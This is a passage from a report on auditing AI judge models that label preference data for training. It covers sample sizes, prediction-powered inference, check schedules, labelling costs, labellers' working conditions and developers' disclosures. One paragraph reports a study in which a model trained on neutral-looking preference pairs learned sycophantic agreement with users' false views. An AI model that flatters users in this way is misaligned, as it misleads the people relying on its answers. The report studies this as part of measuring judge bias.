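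In the invented example, the first judge is 2 points from the standard and the fifth is 10 points away. A sample of 97 would probably miss the problem until about the fifth generation. Even 2,401 labels would barely be enough for the first judge. If people's true rate were exactly 2 points below the judge's, the estimate would fall within the margin of error about half the time, and the developer would see no significant difference. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 4,900 human labels, nearly as many as the 5,000 contested pairs in each generation.

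Most developers would probably do better to accept a wider margin at first and collect more labels when a result looks suspicious. They can also combine results over several generations. A gap of 3 points in one sample of 385 could easily be chance, but gaps of 3, 4 and 6 points in three consecutive samples are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Using the judge to reduce the sample

Judge labels cost little, and they contain some information about what people would say. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to correct a large set of model predictions. Applied to the contested pairs, the estimate is

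people's rate = judge's rate on the pairs it alone labelled − (judge's rate − people's rate) on the pairs that both labelled.

Suppose the slanted judge chooses "settled" in 71% of a very large set of pairs and, on the anchor sample, chooses it 20 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate that people would choose "settled" in 51% of the large set.

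The margin of error is

1.96 × √(V(judge − people)/n + V(judge)/N),

where n is the number of pairs that both labelled, N is the number that only the judge labelled, and V is a variance, with "settled" counted as 1 and "open" as 0. If N is unlimited, the second term disappears. What remains is the variance of the disagreements, which is smaller than the variance of the human labels when the judge is reasonably good. For the even judge it is 0.2 instead of 0.25, so the developer needs a fifth fewer human labels.

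A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic adjusts the weight given to the judge's labels, down to zero if they carry no information. The table shows how many human labels are needed for a 2-point margin when judge labels are unlimited.

| Method | Even judge | Slanted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| Prediction-powered | 1,921 | 1,537 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1,537 | 1,372 |

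The judge whose errors all run in the same direction saves more human labels than the one whose errors run both ways, because a small sample is enough to estimate precisely how much to correct for them. A biased judge can therefore be useful for measurement even if nobody should train on its labels.

The savings shrink if judge labels are limited. With 5,000 pairs labelled only by the even judge, the basic method would need about 3,700 human labels, more than if the developer ignored the judge. The tuned method would need about 1,760.

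The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that its confidence intervals are reliable where those of an earlier method were not. But in its standard form, the human-labelled pairs must be drawn at random from the same population as the rest, and the judge must not have been trained on them. A developer that trained its judge on those pairs would see small disagreements on them and wrongly conclude that the disagreements were small everywhere.

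### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues show that these savings cannot be very large. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, no unbiased method that samples at random can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The even judge has a correlation of 0.6, so its limit is a factor of 1.56. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If people and a judge each chose answer A in 90% of pairs, but independently of each other, they would agree 82% of the time and the judge's labels would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

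Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the saving was always less than a factor of two.

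That result fits questions with correct answers better than contested ethical ones, where a judge has no obvious accuracy to compare with the model's. But disagreement among people sets a similar limit there. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If contested pairs divided people to the same degree and their choices were balanced overall, even a judge that always matched the majority would match an individual labeller no more than 84% of the time. Using the judge would then reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most about 1.85, to roughly 1,300 for a 2-point margin. A better judge could not reduce this number further, because the remaining variation comes from disagreement among people.

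### Deciding whether a judge can replace a person

A developer may want a yes-or-no answer about whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It works in four steps:

1. Set one person aside, and compare that person's labels and the judge's with the labels of everyone else.
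2. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's after subtracting an allowance from the person's. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels, and is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
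4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on a dataset of rated summaries, but two passed on the summaries when given four examples. The MT-Bench experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time, and the test is harder to pass when people disagree.

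The test has a weakness when the developer cares about the balance between views. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always predicts the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of a large group prefers the "settled" answer in every contested pair. A judge that always chose "settled" would pass easily, though it would choose that answer 40 percentage points more often than the group does. Training on its labels would remove the minority's view. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that accounts for minority opinions, and a developer would need something similar for ethical questions.

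The recommended sample is also too small to detect slow drift, since 100 items give a margin of error of about 10 points. The test is a reasonable way to choose a judge for a task, but it does not replace repeated measurement of the judge's bias.

### A separate sample for each rare topic

Suppose a judge chooses the "settled" answer in all 5,000 contested pairs, while people split evenly. Its overall agreement can still look respectable.

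| Subject | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Contested ethical views | 5,000 | 50% |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 81.6% |
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 80% |

A random sample of 2,401 pairs from the whole dataset would include only about 120 that concern contested ethical views, which gives a margin of error of 9 points on that subject. To get 2,401 contested pairs this way, people would have to label about 48,000 pairs. Sampling the contested pairs separately avoids nearly all of that work.

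In practice, models often perform better on some subjects than on others. Calderon and colleagues split a dataset about emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers into ten aspects. Every model passed their test on sensitivity, but none passed on four others, and the difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. In a dataset of skin lesions, every model passed on colour but the models struggled with shape. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluation can become biased when a judge performs unevenly, and allows a separate correction for each part of the data.

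Sampling ten rare subjects separately would take about 24,000 labels in total for a 2-point margin on each, or 3,850 for a 5-point margin. A developer has to decide which subjects justify the narrower margin. It can only sample subjects it has thought of, so a small random sample of the whole dataset is also worth keeping. Someone reading the disagreements in that sample may notice a subject that nobody had listed.

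### Choosing which items people label

Another way to use limited human effort is to send people the items on which their labels should help most. Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels. They used these predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people and which to a language model. This method optimizes whatever performance measure the developer chooses, so it may send people few ethical comparisons if that measure contains few questions about ethics.

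A simpler router uses the judge's own confidence. Dorner and colleagues discuss a method by Jung and colleagues in which judges abstain when unsure, and warn that this can add a new bias if abstentions are related to how well the evaluated model performs. A judge that has thoroughly learned a value error may also be confident where it is wrong. Suppose the slanted judge passes its 20 least certain pairs out of 100 to people, and five of its 20 errors are among them. People correct those five, but the labels still favour "settled" answers by 15 points.

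Routed pairs also make a poor anchor sample. In this case, the judge was wrong on 25% of the pairs it passed on and 19% of the ones it kept, so its error rate on the first group would overstate its error rate on the second. With another judge, the difference could be much larger. To avoid this while still using routing to improve the training data, the developer can reserve some randomly chosen pairs for people regardless of the judge's confidence. Alternatively, it can give every pair a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, so that a pair with a 10% chance counts ten times.

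### How often to check

Li and colleagues give a formula for the longest gap between checks. They apply it to steps in a task, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits and tests a program, but a model generation can also serve as the step. Let p be the probability that a generation stays within tolerance, given that every generation since the last successful check has done so. The probability that L generations in a row all stay within tolerance is then p^L. If the developer wants that probability to be at least τ, the longest gap is

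L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

| Probability that a generation stays within tolerance (p) | Longest gap for even odds (τ = 0.5) | Longest gap for 90% (τ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 generations | 1 generation |
| 0.95 | 13 generations | 2 generations |
| 0.99 | 68 generations | 10 generations |

With p at 0.95, checks can be 13 generations apart if the developer accepts even odds, but only 2 apart if it wants a 90% chance. A developer that trained a new generation every four months would go more than four years between checks if they were 13 generations apart.

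In practice, nobody knows p. Li and colleagues say that it can only be validated in each deployment, and a single developer has few generations to estimate it from. If five generations in a row stayed within tolerance, p could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. Showing that p is at least 95% would take 59 generations without a failure, and the developer would have to check each one for failure. By then, changes in training methods would have made the early results irrelevant.

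The probability may not be constant either. In the invented example, the judges drift by 2 points per generation, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the first two judges are certain to pass and the third is certain to fail. No single value of p describes this pattern, and a run of successful checks would give false reassurance.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the checks. Li and colleagues use q for the probability that a check finds and corrects an existing error. Suppose p is 0.95 and the developer checks every generation. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 0.5% if q is 0.99 and at most 22% if q is 0.5. Frequent checks are therefore less effective if the samples are too small to detect the expected drift.

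Until a developer has good evidence about its own judges, the sensible default is to check every generation before using its labels for training. A new base model, set of principles or kind of answer from the assistant justifies an extra check, because earlier results may no longer apply.

### After a failed check

The developer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. It could, for example, act on any gap of more than 5 points that is also statistically significant. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release a model will find it easy to dismiss a bad result.

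When a check fails, the developer should first repeat the measurement on new pairs. If a developer tests ten subjects and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The developer should also look at the control items, the pairs that haven't changed. If people's choices on these have moved by as much as the gap, the people may have changed rather than the judge.

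If the gap persists, the developer should stop using the judge's labels on that subject and have people label those pairs in the meantime. The judge can keep labeling subjects on which it has passed. The developer can then use provenance records to find the labels the judge has produced since its last successful check and the models trained on them. There would be 5,000 contested labels if the judge is checked every generation, but there could be 65,000, spread across a whole line of models, if 13 generations pass between checks.

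Prediction-powered inference can correct the slanted judge's overall rate from 70% to 50%, but it does not identify which labels are wrong. Those labels stay in the dataset and would still affect a model trained on it, so people have to relabel the pairs. Knowing the direction of the bias can reduce this work. All of the slanted judge's errors were "settled" verdicts, so people would need to review only the 3,500 of 5,000 pairs that received that verdict.

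The developer can then retrain or replace the judge, or rewrite its principles, and test the result on a new anchor sample. The sample should be new because if the team tried 20 versions of a principle and kept the one that best matched human judgments on the same 385 pairs, some of the apparent improvement would be luck. Any model already trained on the faulty labels needs its own test, since correcting the dataset does not change the model.

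Sometimes the review will favour the judge, for instance if most people in the sample relied on the same factual mistake. The developer can then keep the judge's labels, but someone with the authority to set the standard should make that decision and record the reasons. Without a record, the next team to find the same gap would not know whether the previous team had accepted it or missed it.

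## What the measures cost

Checking a judge model or correcting its labels requires human labellers, and paying a person to compare two answers costs roughly a hundred times as much as having a model do it. The total depends mainly on how many subjects a developer covers and how expert its labellers are. In the invented example, an audit of one subject could cost $2,400, while an expert audit of fifty subjects could cost more than $6 million.

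### The price of a model's label

Using prices from 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. Their judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning to compare two summaries, and they asked for each verdict twice. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4, a label cost

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

The estimated cost of a human label is Google Cloud's charge of about $0.11 per 50 words, applied to the 304 words a labeller had to read. The researchers worked at Google, which sold that service. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers, hiring experts and setting up the judge.

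Prices have fallen since. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists that model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives $2 and $12 for the mid-range version, Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the cheapest, Luna. The table applies these prices to the same comparison. The last column allows for a judge that reasons at greater length, since OpenAI charges for reasoning as output.

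| Model | Cost per label with 61 tokens of reasoning | With 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 price) | 5.7 cents | 17 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 cents | 4.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.5 cents | 2.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.05 cents | 0.3 cents |

These are the seller's prices. Sol's is a promotional price that runs until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). At the earlier price, the short Sol label would cost 1.2 cents.

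Researchers who buy such labels report similar costs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a rough range of 1 to 5 cents per judgment, based on earlier studies. One cent is therefore a reasonable working figure, and at that price 100,000 AI labels cost about $1,000. At the GPT-5.6 prices in the table, they could cost from $50 to $4,700.

### The price of a person's judgment

The price of human judgment varies more, because some judgments take seconds and others take an hour. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid $416 for people to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, or 8.3 cents per comment. At the stated wage of £9 ($12) an hour, that pays for about 25 seconds per comment. At the same wage, a five-minute comparison of two answers about ethics would cost $1.

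Unusable work raises the price of human annotation. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports paying crowd workers 41 cents per example to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. So many workers' answers had to be discarded that each usable example cost 93 cents. Examples from local students, who were recruited more carefully, cost 69 cents each.

Lambert, who writes from the buyer's side, puts the cost of a human preference comparison at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. AfterQuery, which sells training data, cites unnamed estimates that put a high-quality comparison at several dollars. The figures are compatible, but a seller's price estimate deserves some caution.

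Expert judgment can cost far more. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates that a scientist's review of one research proposal takes $54.90 of staff time, while a model can compare two proposals for half a cent. The $54.90 is not a market price. Reviewing a proposal is also harder than choosing between two chatbot answers, so $55 is best treated as the upper end of the cost of a difficult ethical comparison.

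### How much reaches the expert

A developer that hires experts through a supplier pays the supplier as well as the experts. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from financial documents obtained by The Information and reported in two Chinese press accounts, 周 (2026), *揭秘Mercor*, and 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

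At that split, a $10 comparison pays the expert about $6.70. To earn $60 an hour, the expert would have to complete one every six to seven minutes. At the same hourly rate, a contested ethical question that warrants 20 minutes would pay the expert $20 and cost the developer $30.

The contractors' share of revenue may shrink. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay counts as a direct cost, that would leave them at most 44% of revenue in 2030. A rising price per label would then be poor evidence that labellers were better paid or more careful.

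### A budget for the invented example

The main cost of provenance records is the engineering work to make the labelling tools fill them in automatically. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month and the work takes one to three months, the one-time cost would be $20,000 to $60,000. Storage costs very little, since 100,000 records of 2 kilobytes each take up only 200 megabytes.

The cost of the other safeguards is mostly the number of human labels multiplied by the price of each. With a human share of 50%, for example, the developer pays $50,000 for 50,000 human labels at $1 each and $500 for 50,000 judge labels at $0.01 each, or $50,500 in total. The table leaves out the cost of the judge's labels because it is so small.

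| Measure, per model generation | Human labels | At $1 | At $10 | At $55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of 10% | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Human share of 50% | 50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2.75 million |
| Human share of 50%, contested views only | 2,500 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $138,000 |
| New collection, whole dataset | 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $5.5 million |
| New collection, contested views only | 5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $275,000 |
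| Audit of one subject, 2-point margin | 2,401 | $2,400 | $24,000 | $132,000 |
| Audit of fifty subjects, 2-point margin | 120,050 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $6.6 million |
| Audit of fifty subjects, 5-point margin | 19,250 | $19,000 | $193,000 | $1.06 million |

A precise audit of fifty subjects takes more labeled pairs than the training set contains. If the subjects divided the dataset evenly, each would have only 2,000 pairs, so the developer would have to generate more pairs just for the audit.

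Collecting 5,000 new labels on contested views also satisfies any minimum human share for those views, so the developer does not pay for both. The audit still needs its own labels. The new collection and an audit of one subject require 7,401 labels and cost between $7,400 and $407,000 per generation. With three generations a year and labels at $10 each, the total is about $222,000 a year, plus the one-time cost of the records.

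### What targeting saves

Limiting human labels to contested views cuts their cost to a twentieth in this example, because contested views make up a twentieth of the data. Wei and colleagues measured a smaller saving in the image test where they set a minimum share for each of four vulnerable categories. They assigned each image a cost in abstract units, from 1 for a common category such as airplanes to 25–30 for the vulnerable ones.

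| Real images used | Share of training data | Average cost per image | Total cost | All four targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 50% | 16.4 | 41,000 | No, missed all four |
| Spread evenly | 80% | 16.4 | 65,600 | Yes |
| Designed for the targets | 33% | 26.81 | 44,043 | Yes |

The designed set used more expensive images but far fewer of them, and cost 33% less than the even set that met the targets. But Wei and colleagues report only two even mixtures, and a mixture between those two might have met the targets more cheaply. If each category's share changed linearly between them, an even set costing about 54,600 units would have been enough, and the saving would fall to 19%. The result also comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the costs.

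The invented example assumes that all pairs cost the same to label. Targeting would save less if contested pairs cost more. If experts had to label the contested pairs at $10 each while crowd workers could label the rest at $1 each, labelling half of the contested pairs would cost $25,000 and labelling half of all pairs would cost $72,500, so targeting would save about two thirds.

### Delay

Human data also takes time to obtain. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope the model improves by the fourth or fifth week. In busy fields such as mathematics and programming, buyers have to book labellers weeks in advance. Frontier developers released models only weeks apart in 2026, so a contract like this could still be running when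 a newer model replaces the one whose answers people are comparing.

The labelling itself is much quicker. At five minutes per comparison, an audit of 2,401 pairs takes 200 hours, or two and a half working days for ten people. Labelling 50,000 pairs takes about 4,200 hours, or ten to eleven working days for 50 people. A developer can avoid much of the remaining delay by agreeing the contract, writing the instructions and training the labellers before the new model is ready.

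Published estimates of labelling time need careful reading. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its automated test of judge models with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. It assumes a price of $0.0022 per token and a speed of 260 tokens a minute, which comes to about $34 an hour. But the 100-day figure is correct only for one person working around the clock. Ten people working eight-hour days would need about 30.

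For a large company, delay may cost more than labels. *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reports revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, or $165 million a week. If holding back a model for a week lost 1% of that week's revenue, the loss would be $1.7 million, more than the cost of a precise audit of fifty subjects at $10 per label. The 1% is an assumption, and the actual loss could be close to zero because the old model keeps earning money during the delay, or much larger if customers left for a competitor.

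### Burdens on workers

The price of labelling does not reflect the unpaid time and sudden loss of work that some labellers face. The news site bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who evaluated answers for a leading AI company. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen in the hope of finding a task. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Another contractor told bianet that his team of 30 learned by email, without warning, that their two-year project had ended.

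Two anonymous accounts cannot show how common these conditions are, but other workers have made similar complaints in court. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, invasive screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material.

These conditions also affect the quality of human judgments. Someone who loses pay for taking too long has a reason to guess or ask a chatbot. Collecting labels once per model generation could worsen these conditions, because the work comes in a burst and then stops. A developer could instead pay labellers for the whole period. At $34 an hour, the ten people in the audit would earn $6,800 for their 200 hours of labelling, or $13,600 if each were paid for a full 40-hour week. The extra $6,800 would remove the pressure to rush and the unpaid waiting.

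### Burdens on small developers

A small developer needs as many labels as a large one to measure a bias with the same precision, so the safeguards take a larger share of its budget. It may also wait longer for the labels. According to Lambert, suppliers favour large contracts and customers that have influential brands or might spend more later, and a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Buyers have sometimes had to threaten legal action to receive data they had contracted for, which is harder for a developer without lawyers.

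Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data opened this kind of training to developers who could not afford human data. A rule requiring 50% human labels throughout a dataset would shut some of them out again. At $10 per label, that rule would cost $500,000 in the invented example, or half of a $1 million budget. The narrower rule for contested views would take 2.5% of the same budget.

Many small developers use the same few commercial models as judges, so they could split the cost of auditing each model. Each developer would still have to test the judge on a sample of its own assistant's answers, because a judge's errors can depend on the answers it is judging.

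### Comparison with real budgets

A 50% human share at $10 per label costs the same as the smaller contract that Lambert describes. If limited to contested views, the new collection and audit would cost $74,000 at the same price per label, about 15% of the contract. That is small compared with the millions of dollars that Lambert thinks developers probably spend on human data that never reach their final models.

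For a frontier company, even the most expensive audit in the table is affordable. Palazzolo and colleagues report that OpenAI used up $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025. An expert audit of fifty subjects would have cost about 0.3% of that. The $2.5 billion covers the whole company and doesn't show how much it spent on training or data, but it suggests that a company of that size could afford to check its judges.

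### Where the money does most

A developer that already has good reason to think its judge is biased on a subject should start by buying human labels for training on that subject. The table shows how quickly the returns diminish by applying the earlier bias formula to the 5,000 contested pairs at $1 per label. It assumes that each judge adds 2 points of bias and people add none.

| Human share of contested pairs | Cost per generation | Eventual label bias | Extra cost per point of bias removed |
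|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | 18 points | |
| 25% | $1,250 | 6 points | $63 |
| 50% | $2,500 | 2 points | $313 |
| 75% | $3,750 | 0.7 points | $938 |

Moving from 10% to 25% is the best value in the table. After 50%, each point costs 15 times as much to remove, and the money would probably be better spent on another subject.

If the developer does not know which subjects are affected, auditing them is better value. The audit can begin with a rough check of fifty subjects at a 10-point margin, which takes 97 labels each, or 4,850 in total. If five subjects look suspicious, including two or three by chance, precise audits of those five bring the total to 16,855 labels, about a seventh of the number needed to audit all fifty precisely. However, the rough check misses most biases of only a few points.

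The value of provenance records depends on how likely the developer is to find a faulty judge later. Suppose a developer has pooled 25,000 contested labels from five generations, then finds that a judge responsible for 5,000 of them was biased. With records, people relabel only those 5,000 pairs. Without records, they relabel all 25,000, which costs an extra $20,000 at $1 per label or $200,000 at $10. If the records cost $40,000 to set up, then at $10 per label they are worth buying for this purpose if the chance of such a discovery is above 20%. At $1 per label, one discovery would not cover their cost, though a developer that wants to enforce a minimum share of human labels needs to record who made each label anyway.

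## What AI companies do and what disclosure rules require

A large AI company could pay for all four safeguards with a small part of its data budget. Finding out whether any company uses them is harder, because developers publish far less about their labels than about their benchmark scores. If a developer says that models supplied all of its labels, readers know it collected no human ones. But a developer that publishes no figures may still keep excellent records and collect human labels every month, so the lack of figures is only weak evidence that a safeguard is missing.

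### Provenance records

Developers that release their training data tend to publish the best records of it. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists the data sources for its open models by number of tokens and links to prompts it used to generate synthetic text. Of the 50 billion tokens used to train the smaller model to handle long documents, 16% came from scientific PDFs with synthetic additions. The total synthetic share was higher because another 66% came from an earlier mixture that also contained model-written text.

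*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also records how many times the model trained on each subset. Six subsets of code from NVIDIA, all labelled synthetic, make up about 5% of the training tokens, and the model trained on each one twice. Another NVIDIA collection, with 5.9% of the tokens, is not labelled synthetic. Readers can't calculate the total synthetic share even from this unusually detailed table.

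Closed developers mostly describe their training data by listing categories. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from the same year, adds labelling services, paid contractors and data the company generated itself. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro includes AI-generated data in a longer list. None of the three cards gives any category's share of the data, or shows whether the company could trace a particular preference label to the person or model that made it.

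### The human share

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data used to turn Nemotron-4 into an assistant, and people supplied about 20,000 examples. In the invented example, a human share of 2% would leave a label bias of 9.4 points after five generations, compared with 10 points with no human labels. But people influenced Nemotron-4 more than their small share of the data suggests, because about half of the human examples trained the reward model, which then chose between many of the synthetic answers.

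Ai2 used no labeller for a large part of Olmo 3's preference data. It had a strong model (Alibaba's Qwen3 32B) and a much weaker one (Qwen3 0.6B) answer the same prompts, and treated the strong model's answer as preferred. The idea is that a model can learn from a clear difference in quality between two answers even if neither is excellent. Wherever the two Qwen models differ in values, the larger model's values become preferences in Olmo's training data, whether or not they are right. For other pairs, a judge model chose the preferred answer.

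*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines 124,942 of these strong–weak pairs. In 3,761 pairs, the user had expressed a false view and only one answer agreed with it. The agreeing answer was preferred 10.6% of the time, so these pairs teach a model to contradict false claims. But the same data could also teach the opposite. The researchers scored each pair by how much an added instruction raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, then trained a student model on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. As the title states, the student picked up sycophantic agreement from data that looked neutral.

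DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes 66,000 comparisons of helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model labelled them, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible answers using the principles in its published constitution, but did not say how many rankings Claude makes or what share of labels still come from people.

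| Data | Source of the preference labels | Human share of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, strong–weak pairs | Assumed from the models' strength | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | An earlier DeepSeek model | 0% |
| Claude | People and Claude | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5 | Not broken down | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not broken down | Not disclosed |

None of these companies has published a minimum human share. The documents show that the Ai2 and DeepSeek data described above would have fallen below one. Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies' data would have too.

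### New human preferences

Less than a year after the Nemotron-4 report, NVIDIA released a set of human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Seventeen models wrote the answers, so only the labels were human. Three to five people judged which answer in each pair was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained why in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

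These judgments were new, but the prompts and answers were slightly old. The prompts came from conversations that ended in April 2023 or April 2024, and the answers came from models that were popular in August 2024. The dataset appeared in March 2025.

The team's method of cleaning the labels matters more for contested questions. For each pair of answers, it kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. It dropped the pair if even those three differed widely, because it thought the task was probably too subjective or someone had missed something. Suppose five people judge a pair about eating meat. Two say answer A is better, two say answer B is better, and one says B is slightly better. The three judgments for B agree most closely, so the dataset records B as better, and a three-to-two split becomes unanimous. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work on programming questions,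 but on moral questions it removes the minority view. It also helps explain the high agreement the researchers report, a weighted kappa of 0.89.

The labels also varied with the supplier. Annotators managed by Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those managed by the translation company Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their annotators differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. A developer that changed suppliers between rounds could mistake such a difference for a change in people's preferences.

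Other companies have collected human preferences repeatedly. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training after pretraining, with new human comparisons in each. Its 2025 announcement of Llama 4 does not give the number of rounds, but states that Meta used Llama models as judges to discard more than half of its instruction data as too easy. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 confirms that paid workers choose between answers and test for safety problems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses whether it collects new labels for every model generation.

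### Checks against human judgment

Public documents contain the least about audits of AI feedback. Developers often report how well a judge or reward model scores on a public benchmark, but the judgments in that benchmark may not be human. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided which answers were correct for some items in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. This favoured reward models that had learned from GPT-4's labels, so a good score could partly reflect the fact that the model and the benchmark both relied on GPT-4.

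OpenAI came closer to an audit in August 2025, when it published a survey in which about 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to value-sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its assistants should behave. The company reported broad agreement and changed some of the rules where people disagreed with them. This was a useful test of the rules and a model's interpretation of them together, but a single survey can't show drift. No company discussed here has published a series of anchor-sample results for the judges that label its training data.

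### The market for human data

Companies still buy human labels, although few are published. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. That figure is plausible but may be high. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the supplier Surge AI had annual revenue of more than $1 billion, and its rival Scale AI had sales of $870 million in 2024. If several labs were each spending $1 billion a year by 2025, either other suppliers received much of it or the market grew very quickly.

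The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 茄子 describes the 70% rise in revenue as year-on-year growth, but the original report compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million.

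Chinese developers buy from some of the same suppliers. The usual estimate is that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces this figure to two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of labelling services. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* names nine US suppliers with Chinese customers and repeats Forbes's report that China provided 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, which suggests that it wants more of this business.

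Suppliers sell some of this data to several buyers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* describes standardised datasets sold "off the shelf". If a developer audits its judge with another company's model, and both companies bought the same experts' labels, the audit may miss a mistake that both models learned from them.

### From ranking answers to writing criteria

Much of this money now pays for tasks that models practise on, rather than for people to choose between answers A and B. Huxiu describes the typical product as a task, an environment in which a model can attempt it, and a verifier that scores the attempt. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides. It is easy to check automatically whether a file opened correctly but hard to check whether the slides are good, so the supplier hires consultants and designers to write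 a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the result.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes how the work of training AI is divided. Some people write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, and others write ideal answers or explain step by step how they reached them. When a customer wants only tasks that its model cannot do, workers must also invent "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. Teams of professionals may spend days producing the emails, spreadsheets and minutes of an imaginary company for the model to work in.

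Huxiu reports that some tasks need rubrics with 40 or 50 criteria, and a few need more than 100. UniPat, a Chinese supplier, has published a set of 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law, with about 22 criteria each.

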